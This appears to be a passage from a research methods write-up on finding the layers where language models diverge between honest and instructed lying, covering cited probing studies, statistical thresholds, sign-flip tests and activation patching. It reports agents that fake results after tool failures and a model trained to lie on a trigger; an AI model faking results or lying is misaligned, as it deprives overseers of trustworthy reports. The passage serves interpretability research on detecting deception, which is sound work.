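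*When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) plotted all four combinations of instruction and truth at each layer of a reasoning model. The pattern changed at layers 43 to 44 and again at layers 51 to 52, and the clusters gradually came back together in the final layers. The paper suggests that this might reflect an internal conflict or moral dilemma. It might also mean that runs heading for the same answer were converging, in which case D3 would shrink relative to D1 and D2. Measuring these distances could settle the question, which a two-dimensional plot can't do.

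*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the distributions of activations before honest and deceptive outcomes. The agents, built on Qwen3-14B, ran into missing files or broken tools and then either admitted the failure or faked a result. Averaged over several detectors, the AUC for predicting deception rose from 0.512 after the first step to 0.800 after ten. The detectors combined all layers, so these results don't show at which layers honest and deceptive processing diverge.

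### Rules to fix before looking at the data

Yang and colleagues set no numerical threshold for the onset of rotation, so another reader of the same curve could place it one or two layers earlier or later. For the answer signal, a usable rule might place the onset at the first of three consecutive layers where the signal exceeds both 10% of its peak and the range expected by chance.

Statistical significance alone would be a poor rule for locating the onset, because with more statements the test would detect a weaker signal and place the onset earlier. The 10% requirement guards against this. Testing many layers also risks false alarms. If each of 32 layers were tested at the 5% level and the tests were independent, at least one would pass by chance 81% of the time. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figure would be lower.

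A sign-flip test can estimate how large the answer signal could appear by chance. For pairs of statements such as "Tokyo is in Japan" and "Tokyo is in Poland", researchers would subtract the false version's activation from the true version's, once under the instruction to be honest and once under the instruction to lie. They would then subtract the lying difference from the honest one, leaving only the answer signal and errors. Next, they would flip the sign of the result for a random half of the pairs, using the same flips at every layer, then recalculate the signal and record its highest value over all layers. After thousands of repetitions, the 95th percentile of these maxima gives a threshold that accounts for the number of layers tested. Unlike shuffling the truth labels, this method leaves no trace of the truth direction in the comparison.

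It also helps to specify a second criterion. Ye and colleagues used two to locate the point at which written reasoning stops affecting an answer, the peak of the effect and its steepest fall, and the results agreed to within one step. For lying, the second criterion could be the layer where D2 first exceeds D3, meaning the answer signal is now stronger than the truth signal. Errors in D2 and D3 are related because both distances come from the same four averages. In *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016) derived formulas for the variances and covariances of a closely related measure that can be used to test the difference between two distances.

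To claim that a result holds for new statements and new wordings, researchers need error bars that account for variation in both. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021) faced the same problem with stimuli and participants in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*. Resampling both at once counts the measurement noise three times and makes the error bars too wide, so they derived a correction. In a language-model experiment, prompt wordings could take the place of participants.

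Behaviour has to match as well. If the model gives the wrong answer in any of the four runs for a pair of statements, researchers should drop the whole pair, since dropping single runs would leave the conditions with different statements. They should also report lying rates separately for true and false statements, to catch models that always give the same answer.

*Rift* (2026) matches behaviour in another way, by training two models to give identical wrong answers. One also learned the right answers and lies only when a trigger appears, while the other was never trained to answer honestly. Comparing them helps separate lying from being wrong, although the fine-tuning itself may leave differences unrelated to knowledge.

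### Patching the layers that the map picks out

Patching can test whether the model uses the three signals on the map. Suppose the answer signal starts at layer 14. In a lying run about "Tokyo is in Japan", one could replace only the part of the activation along the truth direction **v** with the same part from a lying run about "Tokyo is in Poland". If the model hasn't yet worked out its answer, this should change the answer from "False" to "True". A few layers after layer 14, the same replacement should have little effect, while replacing the part along **w** should change the answer.

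If neither replacement has any effect near layer 14, the map shows either a trace that the model doesn't use or the wrong token. Patching the last token alone did little in Llama-2-70b-chat, so both the map and the patches should cover every token from the end of the statement onwards. The controls should include patches of the same size in random directions, at the same layers and tokens.

### What would count against each explanation?

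| Explanation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The split reflects only the wording of the instruction | The context signal survives when the two halves use different wordings, and is larger than for equally elaborate personas that answer honestly |
| The instruction changes what the model takes to be true | Several layers have a truth signal but no answer signal |
| The model keeps the truth and adds the answer | The truth signal falls towards zero as the answer signal grows |
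| The model reverses its truth signal | The truth signal stays level while the answer signal grows |
| The reversal is specific to lying | The same heads reverse "left" and "right" in the puzzle about Alice and Bob |

The test in the second row could support the idea that the model works out the truth and then reverses it, but couldn't rule it out. Even if the truth and answer signals appeared together, the model might have done both at an earlier token, so researchers should repeat the analysis at the end of the statement.

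Sahin and colleagues provide a method for the last row. They estimated a divergence direction for each head from stories about photographs, then added these directions to the same heads while the model answered questions about beliefs. This moved the gap between the two answers' output scores by 23.2, compared with 20.9 for directions from the belief questions themselves. Transfer to code was weaker, where directions from beliefs had 36% of the effect of directions from code. A researcher could do the same with lying and the spatial puzzle. Weak transfer would be evidence of different mechanisms only if the directions worked within their own tasks.
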